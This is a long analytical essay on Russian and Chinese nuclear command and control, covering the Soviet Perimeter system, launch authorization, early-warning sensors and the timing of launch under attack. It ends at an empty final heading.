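The Soviet system was named Perimeter, though Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". Work on it began in 1974, nine years before US Pershing II missiles reached Europe, so it was not originally a response to them. The missiles must, however, have made a sudden attack on Moscow seem more plausible.

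Its central part is a **command rocket**, a ballistic missile with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The first version was based on the MR UR-100, an ICBM. While the rocket flies over the country, it broadcasts coded launch orders to missiles, bombers and stations that can relay them to submarines. A transmitter 1,000 kilometers up has a line of sight to receivers up to 3,360 kilometers away, compared with 360 kilometers for a relay aircraft. One rocket can therefore cover more than 80 times the area, and it needs no surviving cables or masts, but it can transmit only during its single flight.

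Flight tests ran from 1979 to 1982. In a full trial in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched an ICBM at the Baikonur test range, and the missile flew to the target area on Kamchatka. The system went on duty in January 1985.

The fullest account of who launches the command rockets comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on the system and later wrote *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). David Hoffman gives a similar account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). They describe three conditions:

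1. The leadership has activated the system during a crisis, giving permission in advance.
2. The duty crew has lost all contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
3. Sensors show that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory, based on light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure.

If all three hold, the duty crew, which Hoffman describes as three officers in a hardened spherical bunker deep underground, launches the command rockets. Silo-based missiles that receive the rockets' signal can launch without their own crews acting, which greatly reduces the number of people who could refuse. Perimeter in this form is a kind of pre-delegation in which instruments help establish whether the conditions for using the delegated authority have been met.

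The second and third conditions are not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff. That explosion could come from a US attack, another country or an accident with a Soviet weapon. The first condition is a better safeguard because leaders have to decide beforehand to activate the system. But they would be most likely to do so in a severe crisis, when an accident or a small attack would also be easiest to mistake for a large one.

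### Whether a person makes the last decision

Public accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Bruce Blair brought it to wide attention in October 1993. According to the New York Times report on his findings, officials would switch the system on in a crisis, and it would signal the command rockets if sensors then detected an attack on Moscow and the links to commanders broke. In this account, people decide to activate the system, but there is little indication that anyone has to approve the launch. Yarynich replied in the same newspaper in February 1994 with *The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch*, arguing that people kept control throughout and that the system could not start a launch by itself.

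Hoffman writes that Soviet officials considered but rejected a fully automatic system he calls the Dead Hand, in which a computer would have ordered retaliation without a human decision. In his account, they instead built Perimeter, which had a duty crew. But some of the former Soviet officials whom John Hines and colleagues interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) remembered an automatic system as a reality, while others said the military had turned it down.

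Pavel Podvig, who edited the reference book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), treats Perimeter mainly as a means of communication, with missiles that can deliver an order when other links have failed. The missiles are the best documented part of the system, since the Soviet Union flew them in tests and deployed them. They would be useful even if the leadership were still alive. The evidence about the sensors and the rules for the crew comes mostly from the memory of a few participants.

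Yarynich's account of the crew deserves the most weight because he worked on the system. A duty crew would also explain why the Soviet Union built staffed bunkers for it. Hoffman agrees with Yarynich, but his agreement is not fully independent evidence because Yarynich was one of his main sources. The deployed system most likely needed people to launch the rockets, and some officials probably later confused it with the automatic design, though nobody outside Russia can rule out an automatic mode.

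It is unclear how much the crew protected against a mistake. Three officers underground, cut off from everyone, would have had little information beyond their instruments and orders. They could have refused to launch, but they had no way to find out who had attacked or whether a ceasefire was under way.

Yarynich defended the system by arguing that it reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who received an ambiguous alarm could activate Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. His argument resembles the American proposals to decide during an attack but delay the launch, and it depends on enough missiles surviving. Secrecy weakened the system as a deterrent, because an enemy who did not know about Perimeter could still hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership.

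### What is known of Perimeter today

Russian officers have said that Perimeter still exists. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that it was on duty and could send launch orders to missiles that other signals could not reach. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said that the system was working and had been improved, but he feared that few missiles would be left for it to launch after a first strike with medium-range missiles based in Europe. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" as a threat in an online quarrel with President Trump, but he gave no information about the system's condition.

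The original silo-based command rockets left service in the 1990s, and mobile rockets reportedly replaced them. Karakaev's statement supports Podvig's description of a backup link, but it does not show whether the old sensors still work, what conditions the crew must check now, or whether the system stays active in peacetime.

### The American command rockets

The United States had rockets for the same purpose before the Soviet Union did. The Emergency Rocket Communications System began in 1963 with small rockets at three sites in Nebraska. From the late 1960s it used Minuteman II missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. Officers recorded an Emergency Action Message in the missile's UHF transmitter before launch, and the missile broadcast it for up to about 30 minutes to bombers, missile crews and other units within its line of sight.

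The American rockets could broadcast a launch order after other transmitters were destroyed, but they could not originate one if the president was dead. The system had no sensors to judge whether an attack had happened and no preset conditions for a launch, so someone with authority had to give the order first. The broadcast went to crews, who would have authenticated it and turned their own keys, whereas a Perimeter rocket could launch silo-based missiles directly.

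Since the Air Force retired the rockets in 1991, the E-6B and the E-4B have been the main backup if an attack destroys the satellites and the shore transmitters.

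## How Russia organizes nuclear command

Perimeter backs up a chain of command that begins with the Russian president. When the normal system is working, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff confer over a secure network and authorize nuclear use from portable terminals. The General Staff then sends orders to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, and to the navy and the long-range bombers.

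The Russian government has said little about how it commands its nuclear forces. Official documents name the person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons and list circumstances in which Russia might use them. Most other information comes from former officers, a criminal investigation of the failed 1991 coup, and outside specialists who track Russian satellites and radars. Much of it describes the Soviet system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that today's procedure may differ in some respects, though he thinks its basic operation has probably stayed the same.

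### From the president to the forces

Russia's constitution makes the president supreme commander-in-chief, and its military doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* The order would go through the General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that a new National Defense Command and Control Center took over directing the armed forces in December 2014. One of its three parts manages the nuclear forces.

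The Strategic Rocket Forces have their own central command post, in a bunker 30 meters under the town of Vlasikha near Moscow. Four rotating shifts staff it and keep in constant contact with missile posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

Russia's nuclear forces differ in how much they still have to do after an order arrives. The warhead numbers below are estimates from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

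| Force | Warheads | Day-to-day readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based strategic missiles | About 892 deployed | Silo missiles can launch within minutes |
| Submarine missiles | About 704 deployed | Can launch within minutes |
| Long-range bombers | About 200 at bomber bases | Crews would first have to load the weapons |
| Shorter-range weapons | About 1,794 | Warheads apparently in storage, apart from their launchers |

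A separate organization, the 12th Main Directorate of the defense ministry, has handled nuclear warheads since 1958. To use stored warheads, leaders would presumably have to order the directorate to release them and the forces to use them. This makes unauthorized use harder but delays an authorized strike. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping the shorter-range forces on constant alert. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he meant the launchers or the warheads, and they have found no sign that units now keep the two together.

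An exercise on 22 October 2025 followed the official chain of command. Putin supervised by video, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov and General Staff chief Valery Gerasimov were in charge, and the national center coordinated launches from land, sea and air, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*. Such exercises test how orders reach the forces but reveal little about what would happen if one of the three men refused.

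### Kazbek and the Cheget terminals

Kazbek is the automated network that connects everyone involved in commanding the strategic nuclear forces. Senior leaders confer over a linked system called Kavkaz. Cheget is the portable terminal, or "nuclear briefcase", from which a leader sends an authorization code electronically, instead of giving a spoken order as a US president would. Cheget links the president to the top commanders and, through Kazbek, to the rocket forces (BusinessLIVE, 2022).

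Putin, Belousov and Gerasimov are each thought to have a Cheget. All three can join the conference and send a code, but public accounts disagree about how many codes the system needs. Ryabikhin writes that it needs codes from at least two terminals. Kristensen and colleagues write that one of the other two men must cosign Putin's order. Russian Life (2025) reports that both of the other men must confirm it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the other terminals are more likely to pass on the president's decision than to act as a check on it, because neither the constitution nor the doctrine gives the other two men a say.

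The last column of the table assumes that each man has an independent 90 percent chance of being reachable and willing, a figure invented for illustration.

| Rule | Source | Can the president authorize a launch alone? | Can the other two do so without the president? | Chance of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three codes | Ryabikhin | No | Yes | 97 percent |
| The president's code and one other | Kristensen and colleagues | No | No | 89 percent |
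| All three codes | Russian Life | No | No | 73 percent |
| The president decides and the others relay | Federation of American Scientists | Legally, yes | No | 90 percent at most |

Ryabikhin may assume that the president's code is one of the two. If so, his rule matches the one Kristensen and colleagues describe. Podvig finds no reliable information about who must take part in the call, but he is almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. The most likely arrangement today is that the president alone has the legal right to decide but needs at least one other person to carry out the decision. How much protection this gives depends on the other two people, both of whom the president appoints.

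### What happened to the terminals in August 1991

The 1991 coup is the best-documented case of this system under strain. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) contains translated testimony that prosecutors collected from the officers involved. On 18 August the plotters confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. Three officers were on watch with his Cheget in a guesthouse about a hundred meters away. At 16:32 their equipment showed that every line except one radio telephone had failed.

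In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff unit that ran the president's terminal. The next morning, his duty officer told him that a rock slide had broken the cable. Boldyrev had just heard on the radio that a committee had taken power, and he guessed that this was the real cause. That day the General Staff had the terminal and its crew flown to Moscow, with the terminal's memory erased.

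Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the strategic forces through the system without the president's terminal. This contradicts the any-two rule, at least for 1991. Operators in Moscow then switched off the other two Chegets, whose holders both supported the coup. Yet a senior Soviet defense official said the General Staff could still have retaliated without the president. This and Boldyrev's testimony could both be true if the General Staff had another way to send orders. Tsypkin's sources mention a "manual mode" and report that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed not to let the plotters use it.

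The technical barriers therefore kept the plotters from using the terminals, but the commanders' doubts about the coup probably mattered as much. The plotters easily cut off the president because the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran his telephone lines. Later presidents moved their communications and bodyguards to an agency that answers only to the president.

Succession is another weak point. The prime minister takes over if the president is incapacitated, but apparently has no Cheget. In 1996 Boris Yeltsin handed control of the briefcase to his prime minister before heart surgery and took it back when he woke up. The handover worked because the surgery was planned. After a surprise attack on Moscow, officers would have to find the prime minister and provide a working terminal while the network was failing.

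### The preliminary command and the launch order

In peacetime, according to Podvig, the strategic forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. Leaders must first send a "preliminary command", which connects the links that can carry the order but does not launch anything. In a suspected attack, the steps would be:

1. The warning system raises an alarm and grades it as, for example, "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Warning officers may have to confirm it, though the system may pass the gravest alarms upward automatically.
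2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command center checks the alarm and calls the leaders over Kavkaz.
3. If the leaders agree, they send the preliminary command from their Chegets.
4. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack. Soviet planners expected this to be the detection of nuclear explosions on their territory.
5. The leaders send the launch order, or decide not to respond.

Writers name the steps differently. Yarynich, the Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, used "preliminary command" for an order that raises the alert level. Podvig uses the term for a step that combines what Yarynich called the "permission" and the "direct command".

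The preliminary command lets leaders respond to a doubtful alarm without launching missiles, so Podvig thinks they might send it fairly readily. The drawback is that a false alarm could lead them to remove the physical barrier just when everyone expected an attack. The command also gives a reserve command post conditional authority to launch, which is the arrangement behind Perimeter. The designers wanted the whole system to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

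In the mid-1970s, a fault caused the command system to automatically send about thirty command centers of the rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognized the error, but the same skepticism could have slowed their response to a genuine order.

The best-known reported use of the Cheget may not have happened. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket that Norway had launched toward the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar crew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes Yeltsin and the other holders following the rocket on their terminals for about eight minutes, until perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a response. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts that he did, because no disinterested source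 has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. No account describes the leaders sending a preliminary command.

### Why Soviet planners preferred to wait

This procedure grew out of a Soviet decision in the late 1960s to plan to absorb an attack before retaliating. A high-level commission considered launching on warning and rejected it. US missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. Soviet planners also needed only a few missiles to survive. Podvig describes a document based on the assumption that only 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

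In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire sooner, after the first explosions but while the rest of the attack was still arriving. Podvig calls this "launch from under attack", as distinct from the American "launch under attack", which does not wait for the first explosions.

Other specialists give launch on warning a larger role. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2015 that Cold War planners had prepared options for a first strike, launch on warning and retaliation after an attack, and that there was no reason to think anyone had dropped them. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) adds that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly adopted a strategy of riding out an attack. Podvig does not deny that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on warning, but he argues that its leaders would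 have found it extremely risky and had a procedure that let them wait.

### How many warning satellites work

Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, carry infrared sensors in highly elliptical orbits. Russia launched six between November 2015 and November 2022. *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website, listed four that might still be working in January 2026.

That number is uncertain because outsiders have to judge whether the satellites work by how they move. A working satellite normally fires its thrusters periodically to correct its orbit. On 28 December 2025, Podvig reported in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one satellite seemed to be operational. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media summarized his evidence: one satellite had made no routine correction since March 2025, another appeared to have failed after July, and a third had missed a correction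 expected around November.

Other observers replied that the four newest satellites had all begun to drift west at about the same time in September, which looked like a planned move, and that their radio signals seemed normal. On 1 January 2026 Podvig accepted that he might have written them off too soon. The *Blog archive* on his website had no newer assessment as of early December 2026, so the number in service could be anywhere from one to four. Even normal radio signals would not prove that a satellite's infrared sensor still worked.

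Four Tundra satellites should be able to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full planned set of ten satellites, including some in geosynchronous orbit. Each of the older Oko satellites could watch US missile fields for about six hours a day. If a Tundra satellite did no better, four evenly spaced ones would just cover the day, three would leave a six-hour gap, and one would leave 18 hours uncovered. Tundra probably does better because its sensors seem able to detect a missile against the Earth, whereas Oko could detect one only against space.

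### The radars and the Ukrainian strikes

Russia's radar network is in better condition. When the Soviet Union broke up, several of its warning radars were left in other countries. Russia has since built radars of a new type, Voronezh, on its own territory, using sections largely assembled in factories. The table combines the list on Podvig's website with later information about individual sites.

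| Type | Sites | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voronezh | Vorkuta and Mishelevka (two each), Lekhtusi, Kaliningrad, Barnaul, Yeniseysk, Orsk | Listed as operational |
| Voronezh | Armavir (two) | Listed as operational, but apparently damaged in 2024 |
| Voronezh | Olenegorsk | Largely built by 2021; current status uncertain |
| Daryal | Pechora | Operational |
| Dnepr | Mishelevka, Olenegorsk | Listed as operational, but Olenegorsk is uncertain |
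| Volga | Baranovichi, in Belarus | Operational |

Ukrainian drones hit Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both radars. As of August 2026 it was not publicly known whether the radars were working again. Drones also reportedly attacked the radar at Orsk on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether they damaged it.

The Armavir radar faces south, so losing it would weaken Russia's view of missiles from the Mediterranean or the Middle East but would do little to hide US ICBMs coming over the Arctic. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war, but the radars also serve Russia's nuclear forces, so an attack on them could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. According to Ryabikhin, an earlier proposal would have had Russian doctrine treat an attack on the warning system as a sign of impending nuclear attack, but the final version left this out. The 2024 policy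 does allow nuclear use if an enemy's actions against critical facilities would disrupt a nuclear response, and a strike on a warning radar might meet that condition.

### Whether two kinds of sensor can confirm an attack

Russia can probably confirm some attacks with both infrared satellites and radar, but it cannot count on doing so at every hour and from every direction. This is mainly because of the limits of its satellites, but geography also contributes, since Russia has no equivalent of the US radars in Greenland and Britain.

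An ICBM flying from Montana to Moscow on an efficient path would travel about 8,200 kilometers. By the horizon calculation used for US radars, a radar on Russia's Kola Peninsula could first detect it about 11 minutes after launch, leaving roughly 17 minutes before impact. For most of those 11 minutes, Russian officers would have only the satellites' report. If no satellite was watching, they would have no warning until the radar detected the missile.

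Ryabikhin writes that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before the radars do, which could be true of a submarine missile fired from nearby waters but not of this ICBM. Podvig writes instead that satellites would not give Soviet leaders more time to decide. Leaders who wanted both kinds of sensor to confirm a launch would still have to wait for the radar.

The Soviet Union used a different second source to confirm an attack, the detection of nuclear explosions on its own soil. A country that waits for this proof must accept the first explosions, and its command system has to survive them.

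Information from the satellites goes to ground stations at Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow, and near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East, and then to a command center at Solnechnogorsk. Errors can arise at these later stages too. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. A second radar or satellite could have exposed the error if the crews had trusted it over the false tracks.

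### What the 2020 and 2024 texts say about launching on warning

Russia's 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence lists the "receipt of reliable data" on ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions for possible nuclear use. The 2024 version keeps this condition and adds reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other weapons that cross the Russian border. Neither clause requires a warhead to have exploded. According to Podvig, the texts also do not require the attack to be nuclear.

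The official texts describe when leaders may consider nuclear weapons but do not oblige them to fire, so it is an inference that Russia would actually launch on warning. Podvig notes that Russia is technically able to launch on warning, but that the government may have written the clauses to make an attacker less certain. Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear whether the military has changed its plans.

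The clauses also do not define "reliable" data. A strict reading would require matching data from satellites and radars, which Russia may be unable to get for every attack, while a looser one would allow a response to radar data alone. The clause on aircraft and drones is even harder to apply. Podvig says only that Russia "may" be able to detect a massive air attack, and some of the weapons involved would almost certainly be conventional.

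If Russia has changed its procedure to match the texts, the wait for explosions may no longer protect it against a false alarm. If it has not, the texts could mislead an adversary into thinking Russian missiles would leave their silos within minutes.

### Automation and claims about AI

The warning system relies heavily on software. Ryabikhin writes that its designers wanted as much automation as possible and that the system assigns threat levels by itself. An operator reports over a separate channel that the warning was automatic, and can argue that it is an error and should be blocked.

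In September 1983, software at the satellite command center falsely reported several US missile launches, and the alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite image showed no launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles and reported the alarm as false. Hendrickx explains in *EKS* that the Oko satellites' viewing angle left them easily blinded by the setting Sun. Podvig argues that officers higher up would probably have reached the same conclusion without Petrov, and that the most they could have done was seek a preliminary command.

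According to Ryabikhin, the Oko system's designers later removed the operators' visual channel. They argued that the experts who wrote the algorithm were better trained than an operator, whose judgement also depended on emotion. Ryabikhin doubts that designers can foresee every natural event, provocation or human mistake. In 1983 the visual channel gave Petrov evidence independent of the faulty algorithm. Without it, an operator who suspects an error has less evidence to support the suspicion.

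The rocket forces have also automated the delivery of orders. They introduced a fourth generation of command equipment with the Yars ICBM and planned to start adding parts of a fifth after 2016. Ryabikhin writes that the fifth generation will send orders straight to the launchers. This saves time and leaves fewer command posts for an enemy to destroy, but it could also remove people who might notice a mistaken order. He adds that the new equipment can assign targets to modern missiles in flight, but he cites no source for this and may mean changing the target before launch.

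None of this requires modern AI. The warning algorithms he describes come from models of what an enemy might do, and engineers revise them as they gain experience. Ryabikhin repeats a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that AI software runs the central part of Perimeter. This conflicts with Yarynich's account, in which a crew had to launch the command rockets. The claim is weak evidence that the rocket forces use AI, and weaker evidence that they would let it order a launch.

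## How China organizes nuclear command

China's leaders, like Soviet planners in the late 1960s, planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. They controlled their weapons more tightly than the Soviets did, storing most warheads away from the missiles, so crews could not have fired quickly even on a genuine order. China is now building the satellites, radars and silos it would need to fire before enemy warheads land.

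Chinese officials say very little about nuclear command. Much of what outsiders know about the older system comes from Chinese officers' textbooks, official histories and military newspapers. Cunningham (2019) used these sources to reconstruct that system in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. Information about the newer system comes largely from US intelligence.

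### From the party leadership to the launch crews

The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces. It exists as both a party body and a state body, normally with the same members. The party body matters more, because the military serves the Communist Party, which Xi also leads.

The CMC directs most forces through theater commands, each responsible for a region, but it commands the nuclear missile force directly, under regulations it issued in 1967. This force, now the Rocket Force, was called the Second Artillery until 2016. A launch order would probably go from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Center, then to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing, and down through one of six missile bases to a brigade, a battalion and a launch company. Headquarters can also send the order straight to a brigade, battalion or company, which would keep the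 crews in contact if an attack destroyed their base.

The same bases also command conventional missiles, and one type, the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A US strike meant to stop conventional missiles could therefore damage nuclear forces or their command posts. Cunningham found that nuclear and conventional units' communications had become more separate over time, but warned that the trend was hard to confirm and could reverse.

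The navy commands the missile submarines. The air force has a nuclear-capable bomber, the H-6N, which carries a ballistic missile. It is not publicly known whether the CMC would bypass the theater commands for bombers and submarines as it does for the Rocket Force.

### Who has to agree

According to Cunningham, the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, which is made up of the party's seven top leaders, must authorize both a higher nuclear alert and any use of the weapons. Elsewhere in the paper, she names the whole Politburo, which has more than twenty seats. She does not say whether the leaders would need a unanimous vote or a majority, or would simply endorse Xi's decision. China's constitution gives the CMC's chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, so Xi can probably decide for the CMC, but this does not settle whether he also needs the Standing Committee's approval.

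The rule would matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose each of the seven leaders independently has a 90 percent chance of being reachable, an invented figure. Staff could reach the leaders they needed 48 percent of the time if all seven had to agree, 99.7 percent if any four were enough, and 90 percent if Xi decided alone. China has published no order of succession for nuclear authority, so outsiders do not know who could give an order if Xi were dead.

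Chinese nuclear units are known to have gone on alert only once. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Mao's chosen successor, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on alert and dispersed the country's leaders. We can learn little about Chinese nuclear command from this alert, because historians have little reliable information about what Lin intended or what part the missile units played. The units' missiles also could not have reached a Soviet city.

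### The removal of senior officers

The CMC has shrunk from seven members to two. On 28 August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, the commission's second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli from the state commission after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law (AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026)). By late September the Politburo had expelled both men from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

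The only CMC member left besides Xi is General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline. The party gave him a seat on the Politburo on 29 October (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). If nuclear use needs the CMC's approval, only Xi and Zhang can now give it, and Zhang owes his position to Xi.

The removals also reach further down the chain of command. Liu headed the Joint Staff Department, which runs the Joint Operations Command Center, where a nuclear order goes first. The October meeting confirmed the removal of 34 full and alternate members of the party's Central Committee, listed in Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026). About 16 seem to be military officers. They include a Li Wei, apparently the general who in 2024 became political commissar of the Information Support Force, which runs the military's information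 networks.

The Rocket Force has lost two commanders, several of their deputies and a top engineer, according to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). In 2023 China replaced some of them with navy and air force officers. In August 2026 newly promoted generals held key commands across the military, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

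These changes probably affect advice more than the sending of orders. The duty officers and equipment that transmit a launch order are still in place. But Xi would have fewer experienced officers to tell him that a warning looked wrong, and officers who have seen their superiors removed may be slow to report faults or question an instruction. The Department of War expects some short-term harm to readiness but thinks the campaign could strengthen the military in the long run.

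### Warheads kept apart from missiles

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Its missile force trained for a single kind of nuclear operation, a counterstrike after an attack. In peacetime, most warheads stayed in a central depot that China tunneled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. Cunningham describes three alert levels:

| Alert level | State of the missile force | Command posts |
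|---|---|---|
| First (peacetime) | Warheads and missiles apart | Main posts staffed |
| Second | Preparing to carry out a launch order | Reserve and rear posts also staffed |
| Third | Ready to carry out a launch order | Reserve and rear posts also staffed |

A retaliatory launch under this system would go roughly as follows:

1. Party leaders and the CMC order a higher alert.
2. The depot releases warheads, and specialist units attached to the missile units receive and handle them.
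3. The missile units shelter, often underground, while the attack lands.
4. Sensors confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded on Chinese territory.
5. The leaders send a launch order, and the crews check it and fire.

The gap between the first and last steps gives strong negative control. A forged or mistaken launch order would do nothing in peacetime, because the crews who received it would have no warheads. But moving the warheads to the crews takes time. The depot is about 1,200 kilometers from the silo field near Yumen, in Gansu province, so a truck averaging 60 kilometers per hour would need 20 hours to get there. An attack before the depot released its warheads could leave China with few warheads to launch.

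The fourth step does not depend on early warning. In 1974, China began building a system to detect nuclear explosions, and by the late 1980s it had a ground-based network. The military's official glossary lists several ways to detect an explosion, including by its seismic waves, low-frequency sound, radiation and electromagnetic pulse.

Orders could reach the crews by radio, cable, optical fiber or satellite. If all of these failed, officers could carry an order to a missile unit in person. This works only for a force that can wait hours to fire, not one that has to fire within minutes.

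In the 1990s, Chinese weapon scientists asked the United States for help with electronic locks like American permissive action links. The United States did not provide it, and China probably developed its own locks or got help from Russia. Cunningham argues that with such locks, China would not have needed to store warheads apart from missiles to prevent unauthorized use, yet it kept doing so even though this made its force easier to disarm. She also found no evidence that Chinese leaders had pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. Both findings suggest that the leaders chose control over survivability when the two conflicted.

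### The sensors for early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for a Chinese form of launch under attack. It judges that China probably made progress toward this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

China's infrared satellites, called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan or Huoyan-1, are in geosynchronous orbit. China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. That is close to Blair's four minutes for the first US assessment, but the Chinese figure doesn't include the time people would need to judge whether the alert was real.

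China has progressed faster on warning satellites than specialists expected. In 2019 Cunningham wrote that China had none and would probably need about another decade to put a system into operation.

Coverage depends on where the satellites are. A geosynchronous satellite above China cannot see the United States. To view the Minuteman silos in Montana, a satellite would have to be over the Pacific, east of about 172 degrees east, or over the Americas. Satellites would need other positions to watch the oceans where US submarines patrol.

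Large phased-array radars are the second kind of sensor. Three were known in 2019, in Heilongjiang in the northeast, Fujian in the southeast and Xinjiang in the northwest. The Department of War writes that such radars can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away and probably confirm satellite detections.

China's radars would detect a US missile late in its flight. A missile from Montana to the Yumen silos would fly about 9,900 kilometers in 32 minutes. A radar beside the silos could not detect the warhead until about 11 minutes before impact, by the horizon calculation used earlier for US radars. The Heilongjiang site is closer to the middle of the flight path. A radar there might detect the warhead about 17 minutes after launch, or 15 minutes before impact, if it faces the right way and has the range. Russia could detect the missile sooner because it would pass over Siberia. President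 Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a warning system, but whether the two countries share live data is not public.

### What a faster launch requires

The table shows how much time Chinese leaders might have. The flight times assume efficient paths to Yumen, and the second missile starts from the Philippine Sea, 3,900 kilometers away. China's launch times are secret, so the third row uses Blair's estimates of how long the United States takes to authenticate and send an order, prepare the missiles and fire them.

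| Step | ICBM from Montana (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 17 |
| Alert reaches a command center | 4 | 4 |
| Send the order and fire | 10 | 10 |
| **Left to assess, confer and decide** | **18** | **3** |

If the leaders waited for radar to confirm the ICBM, they would have one to five minutes instead of 18. For the submarine missile, they would almost certainly have to act on satellite data alone or ride out the attack.

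**Custody** has to change before China can launch under attack, because the warheads must already be on the missiles. The Department of War estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos, in three fields, with solid-fuel DF-31-type missiles. Crews save time because they don't have to fuel these missiles before launch. But the missiles do not necessarily carry warheads. If the warheads are still in storage, the silos cannot take part in a launch under attack on an ordinary day.

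China could compromise by storing warheads near the silos and mounting them only in a crisis. This would keep most of the old protection in calm periods, but a surprise attack would catch the force unready. China would also have to move many warheads when US intelligence was watching most closely, and US officials could interpret the movement as preparation for a first strike.

Authentication becomes more important once the warheads are mounted. When warheads were stored separately, a crew that accepted a false order had no armed missile to fire. With armed missiles, only codes, locks and the crew's own checks can prevent a launch on a false order. The codes would have to be sent to the silos with the order or stored there in advance, which is quicker but less safe. Staff would also have to confirm the identity of every leader whose consent is required, so a collective approval rule that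 works when there are several hours to decide could use up all the time available.

**Communications** would have to connect the sensors, the leaders and the crews at any hour. China staffs its reserve and rear command posts only at higher alert levels. This is a weak point, because the main posts would have to do everything in a surprise attack. Being able to skip levels of command adds resilience and saves time. If each level took a minute to receive, check and pass on an order, sending it from headquarters through a base, brigade and battalion to a launch company would take four minutes, while sending it directly would take one. The three minutes saved equal the whole decision time in the submarine case. However, officers at the three skipped levels would lose the chance to notice a mistake.

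Launches in September and December 2024 tested parts of this process. In September the Rocket Force fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 kilometers from Hainan island into the Pacific, probably to check the missile at full range and practice a wartime show of force. It was China's first ICBM flight into that ocean since 1980. In December the force fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center into western China. The Department of War takes this as a sign that the force can launch multiple silo missiles rapidly. The December launch is good evidence about the last step, firing the missiles, but little evidence about earlier ones, such as whether a warning reaches the leaders in time.

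A new warning system is likely to produce false alarms while its crews are still learning to recognize them. Some Chinese strategists oppose launching on warning for this reason. A phone call to Washington might clear up a doubtful report, but when the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a call in late 2024, the Chinese military ignored the request.

### Submarines with weapons aboard

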